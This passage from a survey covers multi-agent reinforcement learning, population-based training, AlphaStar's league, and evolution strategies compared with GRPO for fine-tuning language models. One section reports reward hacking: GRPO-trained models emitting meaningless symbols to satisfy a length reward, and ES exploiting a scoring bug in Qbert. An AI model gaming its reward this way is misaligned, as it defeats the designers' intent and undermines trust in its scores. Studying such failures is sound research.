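A shaper maximises its own reward, which may help or hurt its opponent. In Khan and colleagues' experiments with the game "prisoner's dilemma in the Matrix", both players gained. Shaper quickly collected most of the coins, especially the "defect" ones, leaving the opponent with "cooperate" coins, and the opponent learned that playing them was rewarding. In the Coin Game, Shaper earned 4.63 and its opponent −3.35, while two naive learners both finished slightly above zero. Shaper first encouraged the opponent to stick to its own colour, then took coins of both colours, cooperating just often enough to keep the opponent from giving up.

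Khan and colleagues point out that the Coin Game is a poor test of long-term shaping. A shaper without memory earned 5.44, even more than Shaper, because the positions of the players and coins often reveal what the opponent has just done. A skilled player can also take so many coins that a beginner has little to learn from.

Shapers that have trained only against naive learners can do badly against each other. Lee and colleagues tested this in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. Each scores 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. Shaper and M-FOS each scored about 3.9 per round against a naive learner by refusing to swerve. When they played each other, they mostly crashed, and Shaper scored 0.26 and M-FOS 0.06.

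Meulemans and colleagues found that two extortioners that continue training against each other in the iterated prisoner's dilemma push each other towards cooperation. Shapers trained from scratch learned to cooperate only if their training group also contained naive learners, since in a group of only shapers, all of them kept defecting. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports a similar path from extortion to cooperation. Its agents first trained against a varied pool of simple opponents, which taught them to adapt during an episode and so made them vulnerable to extortion. The result also held with A2C, a policy gradient method.

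In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) extended Shaper to games with three to five players. They trained it with ES on trials of 1,000 episodes with 100 rounds each, and all the shapers in a group evolved together. One shaper among naive learners usually raised the group's total reward, and by more than LOLA did, but the benefit shrank as the number of players grew.

Adding shapers helped in some games and hurt in others. In a game where only one player has to clear the snow from a road, extra shapers made it easier to leave the work to a naive learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the group did best when about a third of the players were shapers. When there were more, the shapers exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that the total reward fell. In games that need a majority to cooperate, two shapers coordinated in a group of three, but shapers in larger groups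 did not.

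## Systems that combine populations with reinforcement learning

In 2018 and 2019, three programs beat strong human players at complicated video games: OpenAI Five at Dota 2, DeepMind's "For The Win" (FTW) agents at Capture the Flag, and DeepMind's AlphaStar at StarCraft II. All three used policy gradients to set their weights. OpenAI Five had a single learner, while DeepMind trained 30 learners in parallel for Capture the Flag and 12 for StarCraft II.

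### OpenAI Five and its past selves

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy a structure in each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each hero makes about 20,000 decisions. Salimans and colleagues had recommended ES for games like this, which have very many steps and actions with lasting effects. But *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI considered evolution strategies, Q-learning and policy gradient methods other than PPO early in the project, and that PPO was the first to show progress. The paper gives no scores for the alternatives, so this evidence is only anecdotal. Still, the team knew ES well, since it included Salimans and two of his four co-authors from 2017.

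PPO had two likely advantages over ES. The network had about 159 million weights, more than a thousand times the number of decisions that all five heroes make in a game. By the rule from Vemula and colleagues, it is then better to add noise to the actions, as PPO does, than to the weights. PPO could also learn from unfinished games. A game took up to two hours on the training machines, and an early version of the system sent data only when a game was over. By then the policy had changed so much that the gradients were often useless or harmful. The final version sent data after every 256 decisions, or about 34 seconds of play. Plain ES has no score until the game ends, so at two hours per update, the 180 days of training would have allowed only about 2,160 updates.

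The latest version of the agent played itself in 80 per cent of games and past versions in the rest. Each past version had a quality score that fell when the current agent beat it, and versions with low scores were chosen less often as opponents. This works like a hall of fame, but training updated only one set of weights.

People did the rest of the tuning. They chose rewards for events such as collecting resources, and they set how far the five heroes shared them. If hero i earned ρᵢ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

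(1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ is the "team spirit". A low τ early in training reduced the noise from teammates, and the team later raised it to 1. Frequent rewards made training much faster, but PPO could learn without them. In a smaller test with a reward only for winning or losing, the agent still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently.

OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, Team OG, 2–0 in April 2019, in a version of the game restricted to 17 of its 117 heroes. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public. That figure counts as wins the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned; without them it is 99.0 per cent. Training used about 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. A second run that used the final settings from the start used about a fifth as much computing and beat the original in over 98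 per cent of games.

Berner and colleagues repeatedly changed the learning rate by hand, under time pressure, before a tournament in August 2018. They include this episode among their "bloopers" and say that automated systems should set such values in future.

### How population-based training works

DeepMind already had a method for this, population-based training (PBT), which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. Many RL learners train in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters. In one version, each learner repeats this cycle:

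1. Train by ordinary gradient steps for between one and ten million steps of play.
2. Take the average return over the last ten episodes as the learner's fitness.
3. If this is in the bottom 20 per cent of the population, copy the weights and hyperparameters of a random learner from the top 20 per cent.
4. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and go back to step 1.

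PBT changes an agent's weights by gradient steps or by copying them in full from another member of the population. It makes random changes only to the hyperparameters, whereas ES and GAs add random noise to the weights.

A small example from the paper shows why copying weights helps. The true score is 1.2 − (a² + b²), and two learners start with a = b = 0.9. One learner's hyperparameters let it reduce only a, and the other's let it reduce only b. Training alone, each learner ends with one number at 0 and the other still at 0.9, for a score of 0.39. If the weaker learner regularly copies the stronger one's weights, it can reduce the number that the stronger one could not, and the score approaches the maximum of 1.2.

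Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with the same number of learners using fixed, random hyperparameters, which is a fair control because a population of 40 takes about 40 times as much computation as a single run. On a scale where human performance is 100 per cent, PBT raised the average score from 93 to 106 per cent on a set of 3D tasks, from 147 to 181 per cent on four Atari games, and from 36 to 39 per cent on small StarCraft II tasks. On the 3D tasks, copying only the weights or only the hyperparameters worked less well than copying both. Training with PBT's final hyperparameters from the start also did worse, so part of the benefit came from changing them during training.

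PBT's weakness is that it selects on the current score, so it favors quick gains. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training before lowering it. Lowering it early can raise the score at once but limit later progress.

### Evolved rewards in Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) used PBT to choose rewards as well. Its agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena, where two teams of two try to steal each other's flag. A match lasts five minutes, or 4,500 decisions per player, on a randomly generated map that the agents see only as pixels.

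An agent that trained by self-play with a reward only for the result learned nothing. The game also gives points for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, but the best value for each event is not obvious. Each of the 30 agents therefore had its own table of rewards for 13 kinds of event. RL trained each agent's weights to maximise these rewards, while PBT compared agents by their estimated chance of winning. When an agent copied the weights of a stronger one, it also copied that agent's rewards and hyperparameters. Each copied reward or hyperparameter then had a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could copy again.

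Early on, the agents' evolved reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large. It later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag roughly doubled. The population also supplied teammates and opponents, and the system usually matched agents of similar skill.

Each agent trained for about 450,000 games. In a tournament with 40 experienced human players, a team of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two humans. Two professional games testers practised against the agents for 12 hours and still won only 25 per cent of games on new maps, though they found a reliable way to win on one fixed map. The agents hit with 80 per cent of their tags, compared with 48 per cent for humans, but the agents still won more often than humans when the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level.

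To see how well teammates worked together, the researchers removed the opponents and counted how many flags two copies of an agent could fetch.

| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, with the game's standard points as rewards | 9 |
| Population and PBT, with the standard points | 14 |
| Population and PBT, with evolved rewards | 23 |
| The same, with a network that works at two speeds | 37 |

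Evolving the rewards added nine flags. The gain from 9 to 14 could come from the hyperparameters set by population-based training (PBT) or from more varied partners and opponents, since both changed at once. The largest gain came from the network's design, which is unrelated to evolution.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II players build an economy and an army, and there is no single best strategy. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate moves from 971,000 recorded human games (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). This alone made it better than 84 per cent of ranked players. They then improved it with RL, using the result of the game as the main reward.

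During RL, AlphaStar trained in a league of twelve learners, four for each of the game's three races:

- **Three main agents** were the players that DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played 35 per cent of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against past players from the whole league.
- **Three main exploiters** played only against current and past main agents, to find their weaknesses.
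- **Six league exploiters** played against all past players, to find strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

The league regularly saved frozen copies of all the learners as future opponents. After each save, a main exploiter restarted from the weights learned by imitation, and a league exploiter did so a quarter of the time. Main agents never restarted. They played past players with a probability proportional to (1 − w)ᵖ, where w is the agent's win rate against that player and p is a positive number. With p = 2, an agent plays an opponent it beats half the time 25 times as often as one it beats 90 per cent of the time.

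Training AlphaStar took 44 days, used 32 of Google's TPU chips for each learner, and produced almost 900 frozen players. The main agents reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players. Their opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, so the test does not show whether people could learn to exploit it over repeated games.

### Is AlphaStar an evolutionary algorithm?

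Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019) argue that AlphaStar can be read as evolutionary computation. They give three reasons. Its population-based training resembles Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents learned during their lives. Its agents coevolve by training against each other. AlphaStar also resembles quality-diversity algorithms, which look for many different good solutions instead of a single best one.

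They were writing about the version DeepMind announced in January 2019, which they describe as using PBT. The later Grandmaster version does not fit the Lamarckian reading well. Vinyals and colleagues describe no step in which a weak learner copies a strong one's weights. A main agent inherits weights only from its own earlier self, and an exploiter that restarts returns to the weights learned by imitating human play. DeepMind (2019) also states that league training began only with agents trained by supervised learning, not with agents from past experiments.

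Selection in this league therefore determines which agents play each other, rather than which ones reproduce. *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games*, an analysis of 888 agents from the final league, found that main agents were generally stronger than league exploiters. A GA or PBT would tend to replace these weaker agents with copies of stronger ones. AlphaStar kept training them because even a weak player can reveal a flaw in a strong one. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later made exploiters better at finding such flaws by giving them specific goals.

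The other two comparisons are more accurate, since the agents do coevolve and the exploiters add variety by design. But policy gradients produce every improvement in the weights.

Vinyals and colleagues also used shorter training runs, with one race and one map, to measure what the league adds. Elo is a rating scale on which a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
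| Main agents without human data | 149 |
| Main agents, self-play only | 1,519 |
| Main agents, self-play and past opponents | 1,540 |
| With main exploiters added | 1,693 |
| With league exploiters added as well | 1,824 |

The exploiters added 284 rating points, enough to win about 84 per cent of games against the version without them. Human data added far more, 1,391 points. Adding past opponents to self-play hardly changed the rating, but agents trained by self-play alone were more likely to forget how to beat earlier versions. These results support training against a varied population, but they do not show that evolution is a better way to find weights, because the exploiters were also trained with RL.

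### A population that feeds a gradient learner

In the DeepMind systems, every member of the population was an RL learner. Khadka and Tumer's evolutionary reinforcement learning (ERL), from 2018, instead pairs one RL learner with a population evolved by a GA. ERL trains single agents, and MERL later extended it to teams and added a separate team reward.

If one mutated network in a thousand reaches a distant goal, the GA gets one high score and can only keep and mutate the whole network. The RL learner can train repeatedly on the individual moves of that episode, and its value function can learn which positions lead to the goal. The learner must use a method like Q-learning, because PPO could not reuse the stored play in the same way.

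ERL also avoids a problem that Martínez and colleagues met when they started PPO with weights found by ES but an untrained value function. ERL trains its value function throughout.

In their survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making*, Ma, Tang and colleagues (2025) treat an evolving population as one way to scale up deep RL, alongside larger networks and ensembles. They credit ERL with learning from less data when rewards are sparse, and list CERL, ERL-Re² and EvoRainbow as later systems in the same line. In MERL's keep-away task, however, evolution alone did slightly better than evolution combined with RL.

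### Strategies written as code

In all the systems above, the player is a neural network. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, instead evolved players that are ordinary computer programs, using a language model to make the changes. Digital Red Queen used a language model in the same way for Core War, but its programs were short, while these had 500 to 1,700 lines of Python each.

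Their game was a maritime version of capture the flag with three agents a side. They had first tried RL, but their trained policies failed to beat hand-written strategies. They then used four hand-written programs as the starting population for a system called FAMOU, which works as follows:

1. Choose a parent program, favouring those with high scores but sometimes trying one that has rarely been a parent.
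2. Give a language model the program, the rules and the program's results against each opponent, and ask for a complete new version.
3. Test the new program in three games against each opponent.
4. Test the most promising programs again in 20 games per opponent, and add each new champion to the pool of opponents.
5. Double the weight of the opponent that the champion does worst against. If five opponents each count for 20 per cent of the score, the hardest one then counts for 40 per cent and the others for 15 per cent each.

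The language model added tactics that none of the starting programs had. One program, for example, simulated 23 possible headings for the next 1.5 seconds before choosing one.

Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with two similar systems whose opponents never changed, running each system three times for 400 rounds. With the better of two language models, FAMOU's programs won 74.3 per cent of games against opponents from training and 61.7 per cent against new ones. The stronger rival, ShinkaEvolve, won 78.0 per cent against opponents from training but only 34.2 per cent against new ones. Li and colleagues gave each system the same number of rounds rather than the same amount of computation, so FAMOU had the advantage of extra test games. FAMOU's strategy came first in the hardware round-robin and third in the simulation at a 2026 competition.

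It is less clear how much of this came from coevolution. Removing it lowered FAMOU's combined score, which counts both wins and margins, from 0.521 to 0.450. But each version was run only once, and scores from full runs with the same language model had a standard deviation of 0.108. Removing the 20-game tests lowered the score most, to 0.385. Scores from three games had almost no correlation with scores from longer tests, so a system that relied on three-game scores chose its champions nearly at random.

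FAMOU trains no weights, so its results are not evidence for ES over RL, which are both ways of finding weights. A language model can change a whole tactic at once, guided by a description of what went wrong, whereas ES tries random changes to the weights. Gradient training also produced the language model. The failed RL policies were not part of a controlled comparison, but they suggest that for some games the choice between a network and a program may matter more than how the network is trained.

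## Training language models to solve puzzles and play games

Researchers can train a language model to solve a puzzle or play a game itself, rather than have it write a program that plays the game, as in FAMOU. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms used so far, the model is the policy, each token is an action, and a complete answer is an episode.

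The reward often arrives only once, when a program checks the final answer. An answer of 1,000 tokens is then an episode of 1,000 actions with a single reward, and it is hard to learn a value function that accurately scores a half-finished answer. Salimans and colleagues recommended ES for these conditions. But language models have billions of weights, and until 2025 most researchers assumed that ES could not search such a large space.

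### GRPO, the method to beat

The usual RL method for this kind of training is GRPO, a policy gradient method that scores each answer relative to others to the same question. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024, and it became standard after DeepSeek used it to train R1. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each right answer gets a credit of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. It makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, limiting the size of the update as PPO does. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

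Training without a value function saves memory, but it gives every token in an answer the same credit, so the gradient estimate gets noisier as answers get longer.

### How 30 copies can train billions of weights

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to train models with up to eight billion weights, adjusting every weight and using only 30 noisy copies per update. By Kaya and Hashemi's formula, an update from 30 copies of a model with four billion weights has a cosine of about 0.00009 with the true gradient, so almost all of the update is noise.

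This matters less if the task has a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that the score depends on only a few directions in the space of weights. If there are 100 such directions, the part of the update that lies in them is as accurate as it would be for a network with 100 weights, and its cosine with the gradient is nearly 0.5. This may be roughly true of a pretrained model, because it already has most of the skills a task needs and training only has to adjust how it uses them. Qiu and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation.

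*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found some support for it. They trained three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and varied the population of copies. After 300 updates, using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered the reward by 0.035 for the model with 0.5 billion weights, but by only 0.003 for the one with three billion. If every weight mattered, the larger model should have needed the larger population. However, the larger model was already solving about 90 per cent of the problems, so it had less to gain from better updates.

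### The Countdown puzzle

Qiu and colleagues tested ES on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, the player can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. All the copies of the model answered the same puzzles and always chose the most likely token, so their scores differed only because their weights did. To avoid storing a second copy of the model, the program added the noise to one layer at a time and later regenerated it from a seed to subtract it. Qiu and colleagues left out mirrored pairs, ranking and weight decay.

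The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. GRPO used groups of 30 answers, and groups of eight did about as well. All the methods evaluated the same number of training puzzles.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
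| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES did best with every model. Qiu and colleagues used the same ES settings throughout but tuned the GRPO settings separately for each model.

Later results cast doubt on the size of this lead. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared the same ES method with a different implementation of GRPO. On Countdown, GRPO brought the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model to 56.4 per cent, almost four times the score in the table, and ES reached 53.0. With the smallest Llama model, ES scored 15.2 per cent, much as before, but GRPO scored 37.6 instead of 13.0. Abdi and colleagues report the peak of each run, which may explain part of the difference, but GRPO can evidently score far higher with these models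 than it did in the original comparison. Across two models and four tasks, GRPO beat ES in seven of eight comparisons, usually by about four points or less.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that ES and GRPO performed about equally well on a newer Qwen model with four billion weights. After 100 updates, ES scored higher than GRPO on Countdown (75.1 per cent against 74.5), a maths test and a reading test, but much lower on chemistry questions. After 300 updates, it scored higher on all four. ES can therefore train models of this size about as well as GRPO on short puzzles and questions, which few people expected. The evidence that it does much better comes mainly from one study with weak GRPO runs.

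### Is ES more stable and harder to fool?

Qiu and colleagues also claim that ES results vary less from run to run and that ES is less prone to reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way the designers did not intend. Both claims rest on one task, in which they trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close the answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. For the prompt "Name one primary color", the ideal answer was "Red", but any three characters would have earned the same reward.

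Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to output a few meaningless symbols. This stopped when Qiu and colleagues added a large enough penalty for changing the model's output probabilities. Models trained with ES never did this, even without a penalty. Over four runs, the standard deviation of the reward was at most 0.008 for ES and at least 0.038 for GRPO.

Their explanation is that ES raises the average score of many copies of a model with noise added to their weights, and when a model has found a trick, models with slightly different weights are unlikely to score well too. But they did not test how well the trick survives changes to the weights. ES can exploit a faulty score, as it did when it found the bug in Qbert. With a suitable penalty, GRPO also avoided the trick and earned almost the same reward as ES, 0.911 compared with 0.919.

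The claim about stability has some independent support. In three runs by Hoy and colleagues, Countdown scores after the first stage of training had a standard deviation of 0.7 points for ES and 4.9 for GRPO. But ES is sensitive to its noise scale, σ. In Kaya and Hashemi's tests of EGGROLL on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004 lowered the average reward by 70 to 100 per cent.

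### EGGROLL against GRPO

Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL, their fast low-rank version of ES, with GRPO on Countdown. They used each method to train an RWKV model with 1.5 billion weights for eight hours on one GPU, after an automated search for good settings. EGGROLL reached 35 per cent and GRPO 23 per cent, averaged over three runs each.

EGGROLL probably did better than GRPO mainly because it needs less memory. GRPO has to store what backpropagation needs, so it could generate only 64 answers at a time, while EGGROLL could generate 1,024. The choice of model increased this advantage, because RWKV needs a fixed amount of memory however much text it has read, whereas most language models need more with every token. The comparison is fair for someone who has one GPU and wants to train this model, but it does not show that EGGROLL learns more from each answer.

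Sarkar and colleagues also report that a larger RWKV model, with seven billion weights, scored 72.9 per cent on Countdown after training with EGGROLL. They list a score of 52.8 per cent for GRPO, but Qiu and colleagues obtained that score with a Qwen model, so the difference cannot be attributed to the training method alone. Sarkar and colleagues warn that a fair comparison is difficult because Qiu and colleagues do not report their hardware or training time.

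EGGROLL, an evolution strategy, and RL each raised the average score of the same Qwen model with four billion weights from 28.0 to 41.4 per cent over five tests after training on maths problems. Each method did better than the other on two of the tests, though the RL scores came from another group's paper. EGGROLL also uses less memory, which can determine whether training is possible at all. It trained a model with 14 billion weights on 32 GPUs, where GRPO needed too much memory to run, and raised the model's score on a hard maths competition from 13 to 30 per cent.

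### Similar scores from very different weights

Hoy and colleagues found that ES and GRPO reached similar scores but produced very different weights. They trained a model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 ES updates for each, and measured how far the weights had moved. After the first task, the distance was 87.28 for ES and 1.00 for GRPO. After all four, it was 173.00 for ES and 1.84 for GRPO. The two methods moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions.

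Most of the movement under ES is a random walk. ES standardises the scores before each update, so it takes a step of about the same size however little information they contain. If they contained none, the expected squared distance from the start would be

α²Td/N

where T is the number of updates, d the number of weights, N the number of copies, and α the learning rate, here including the factor 1/σ. With α = 0.00075, 100 updates, four billion weights and 30 copies, the distance comes to about 87, and after 400 updates to about 173. Both match the measurements. The useful part of the update is too small to show up in the total distance, yet it is enough to learn the task.

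This random walk could damage other skills. Changes that don't affect Countdown may still affect what the model knows about history, and they keep accumulating after it has learned the puzzle. Abdi and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown and measured its common sense with HellaSwag. ES had almost reached its best Countdown score after 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10 per cent below its best. The HellaSwag score stayed level when they trained the model with GRPO.

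In the experiment by Hoy and colleagues, training on the four tasks with ES lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while training with GRPO raised it to 78.3. On a test of following instructions, however, the score rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 with GRPO. The model trained with ES also forgot some of what it had just learned. In a repeat with a Llama model, the Countdown score under ES fell from 37.4 to 20.3 per cent while the model learned the other three tasks, whereas under GRPO it rose from 37.8 to 40.3.

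Ba and colleagues dispute that large changes to the weights cause forgetting. ES changed their models' weights more than 40 times as much as GRPO did, but the ES models mostly kept their other skills. Ba and colleagues could also undo most of the smaller changes with little effect on performance at the task the model had trained on. They suggest that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted its training set of only 200 examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, but their training curves showed no sign of overfitting.

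The results here also depend on how skill is measured. Ba and colleagues' evidence is strongest when the model may attempt each question 32 times. After ES training, their largest model did slightly worse on single attempts at four of the five tasks it had not trained on.

ES can probably cause forgetting, then, especially if training continues after the score has levelled off, and the amount probably depends heavily on the settings. The formula suggests that forgetting can be reduced by using a larger population, or by halving the learning rate and doubling the number of updates. Both shorten the random walk, and the second halves the squared distance while leaving the expected progress about the same. The formula may also help explain why Nisioti and colleagues found less forgetting with ES than with PPO, since their networks had far fewer weights.

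### One attempt or many

Ba and colleagues found that GRPO improved accuracy on a single attempt more than ES did, but ES did better when only one of 32 attempts had to be right. The table gives average scores on six tasks after training on school maths.

| Model | Attempts | Before training | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| | 32 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
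| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1 | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| | 32 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 |
| | 32 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

GRPO raises the probability of answers that already succeed, so the model tends to repeat them, and rarer solutions can disappear. ES kept the model's answers more varied. The differences are small, and with the largest model, ES barely changed the score for 32 attempts and slightly lowered the score for a single attempt.

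Ba and colleagues also tried half a run of ES followed by half a run of GRPO. In a separate experiment on competition maths, this combination scored 52.3 per cent on single attempts, close to GRPO's 52.9, and had the best score on 32 attempts. With the Llama model in the table, it scored 76.5 on 32 attempts, lower than either method alone.

### Language models that play each other

Countdown has no opponent, and neither does the Sudoku task in which ES overtook GRPO on the longest boards. When language models play each other, RL is the usual way to train them. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes SPIRAL, a 2025 system in which one model plays both sides of a two-player game and learns by policy gradient. SPIRAL keeps a separate baseline for each side, which is that side's average reward, and subtracts it from the reward for each game. If a win is worth 1 and a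 loss −1, a first player who wins 60 per cent of games and loses the rest has an average reward of 0.2. A win then earns the first player a credit of 0.8 and the second player 1.2, so the model gets no extra credit for the advantage of moving first.

Wang and colleagues found that this kind of self-play can stall in games that depend on conversation. They used three games. In one, each player tries to make the other say a secret word. In another, players trade resources, and in the third, they divide a sum of money. When the model played against itself, nearly all matches soon ended the same way. If every match is a draw, the reward and the baseline are both 0, so the model has nothing to learn from. Coevolution on Atari games had the same problem when most players in the hall of fame did nothing.

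Their method, DEPT, detects the stall and changes the baseline:

1. Keep two running averages of the reward for each side, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly.
2. If the two averages agree and nearly all matches end the same way, treat training as stalled.
3. Compare the common outcome with the highest value the fast average has ever had, and any other outcome with the lowest.

If the fast average has ranged from −0.3 to 0.3, then in a complete stall a draw earns −0.3 instead of 0 and a rare win earns 1.3 instead of 1, so training pushes the model to try something else. The method phases in this change as the stall develops.

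Using a Qwen model with four billion weights, DEPT won 56.7 per cent of secret-word games against three fixed commercial models, while SPIRAL won 45.9 per cent. In the trading game, DEPT won 32.4 per cent and SPIRAL won 16.8 per cent. DEPT has no population and makes no random changes to the weights, although its full name includes the word "evolutionary". *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) also trains by policy gradient, with one model taking several roles, including question writer.

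Other systems evolve text instead of weights. FAMOU evolves programs, and *MEMO* (2026) evolves the instructions and notes that a model receives before a game. One search of the preprint literature found no system that uses ES to train the weights of language models in self-play, though it may have missed one. Sarkar and colleagues came closest when they used EGGROLL to train a model to sell shares in a simulated market, which raised its average profit about two and a half times. They did not train the model by RL for comparison, and the other traders' orders came from historical records, so they did not respond to the model. Sarkar and colleagues mention interaction with other agents as future work.

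In games with hidden roles, a model may learn little from the final result alone. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used RL to train models on games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which players talk and vote to expose hidden enemies. The other players were language models that did not learn. When the only reward was for winning, progress was unreliable. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88 during training but ended near 0.38. Rewarding a model for identifying the other players' roles worked better, and in Avalon it raised the accuracy of one model's guesses from about 55 to 78 per cent.

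ES could use either kind of reward, but it would lose an advantage it had in Countdown, where identical puzzles and deterministic answers removed luck from the comparison. Against an opponent that chooses its words at random, luck would affect the results again. If two copies each play 200 games and each wins about half, the difference between their win rates has a standard deviation of five percentage points from chance alone, which could easily hide the effect of a small change to the weights.
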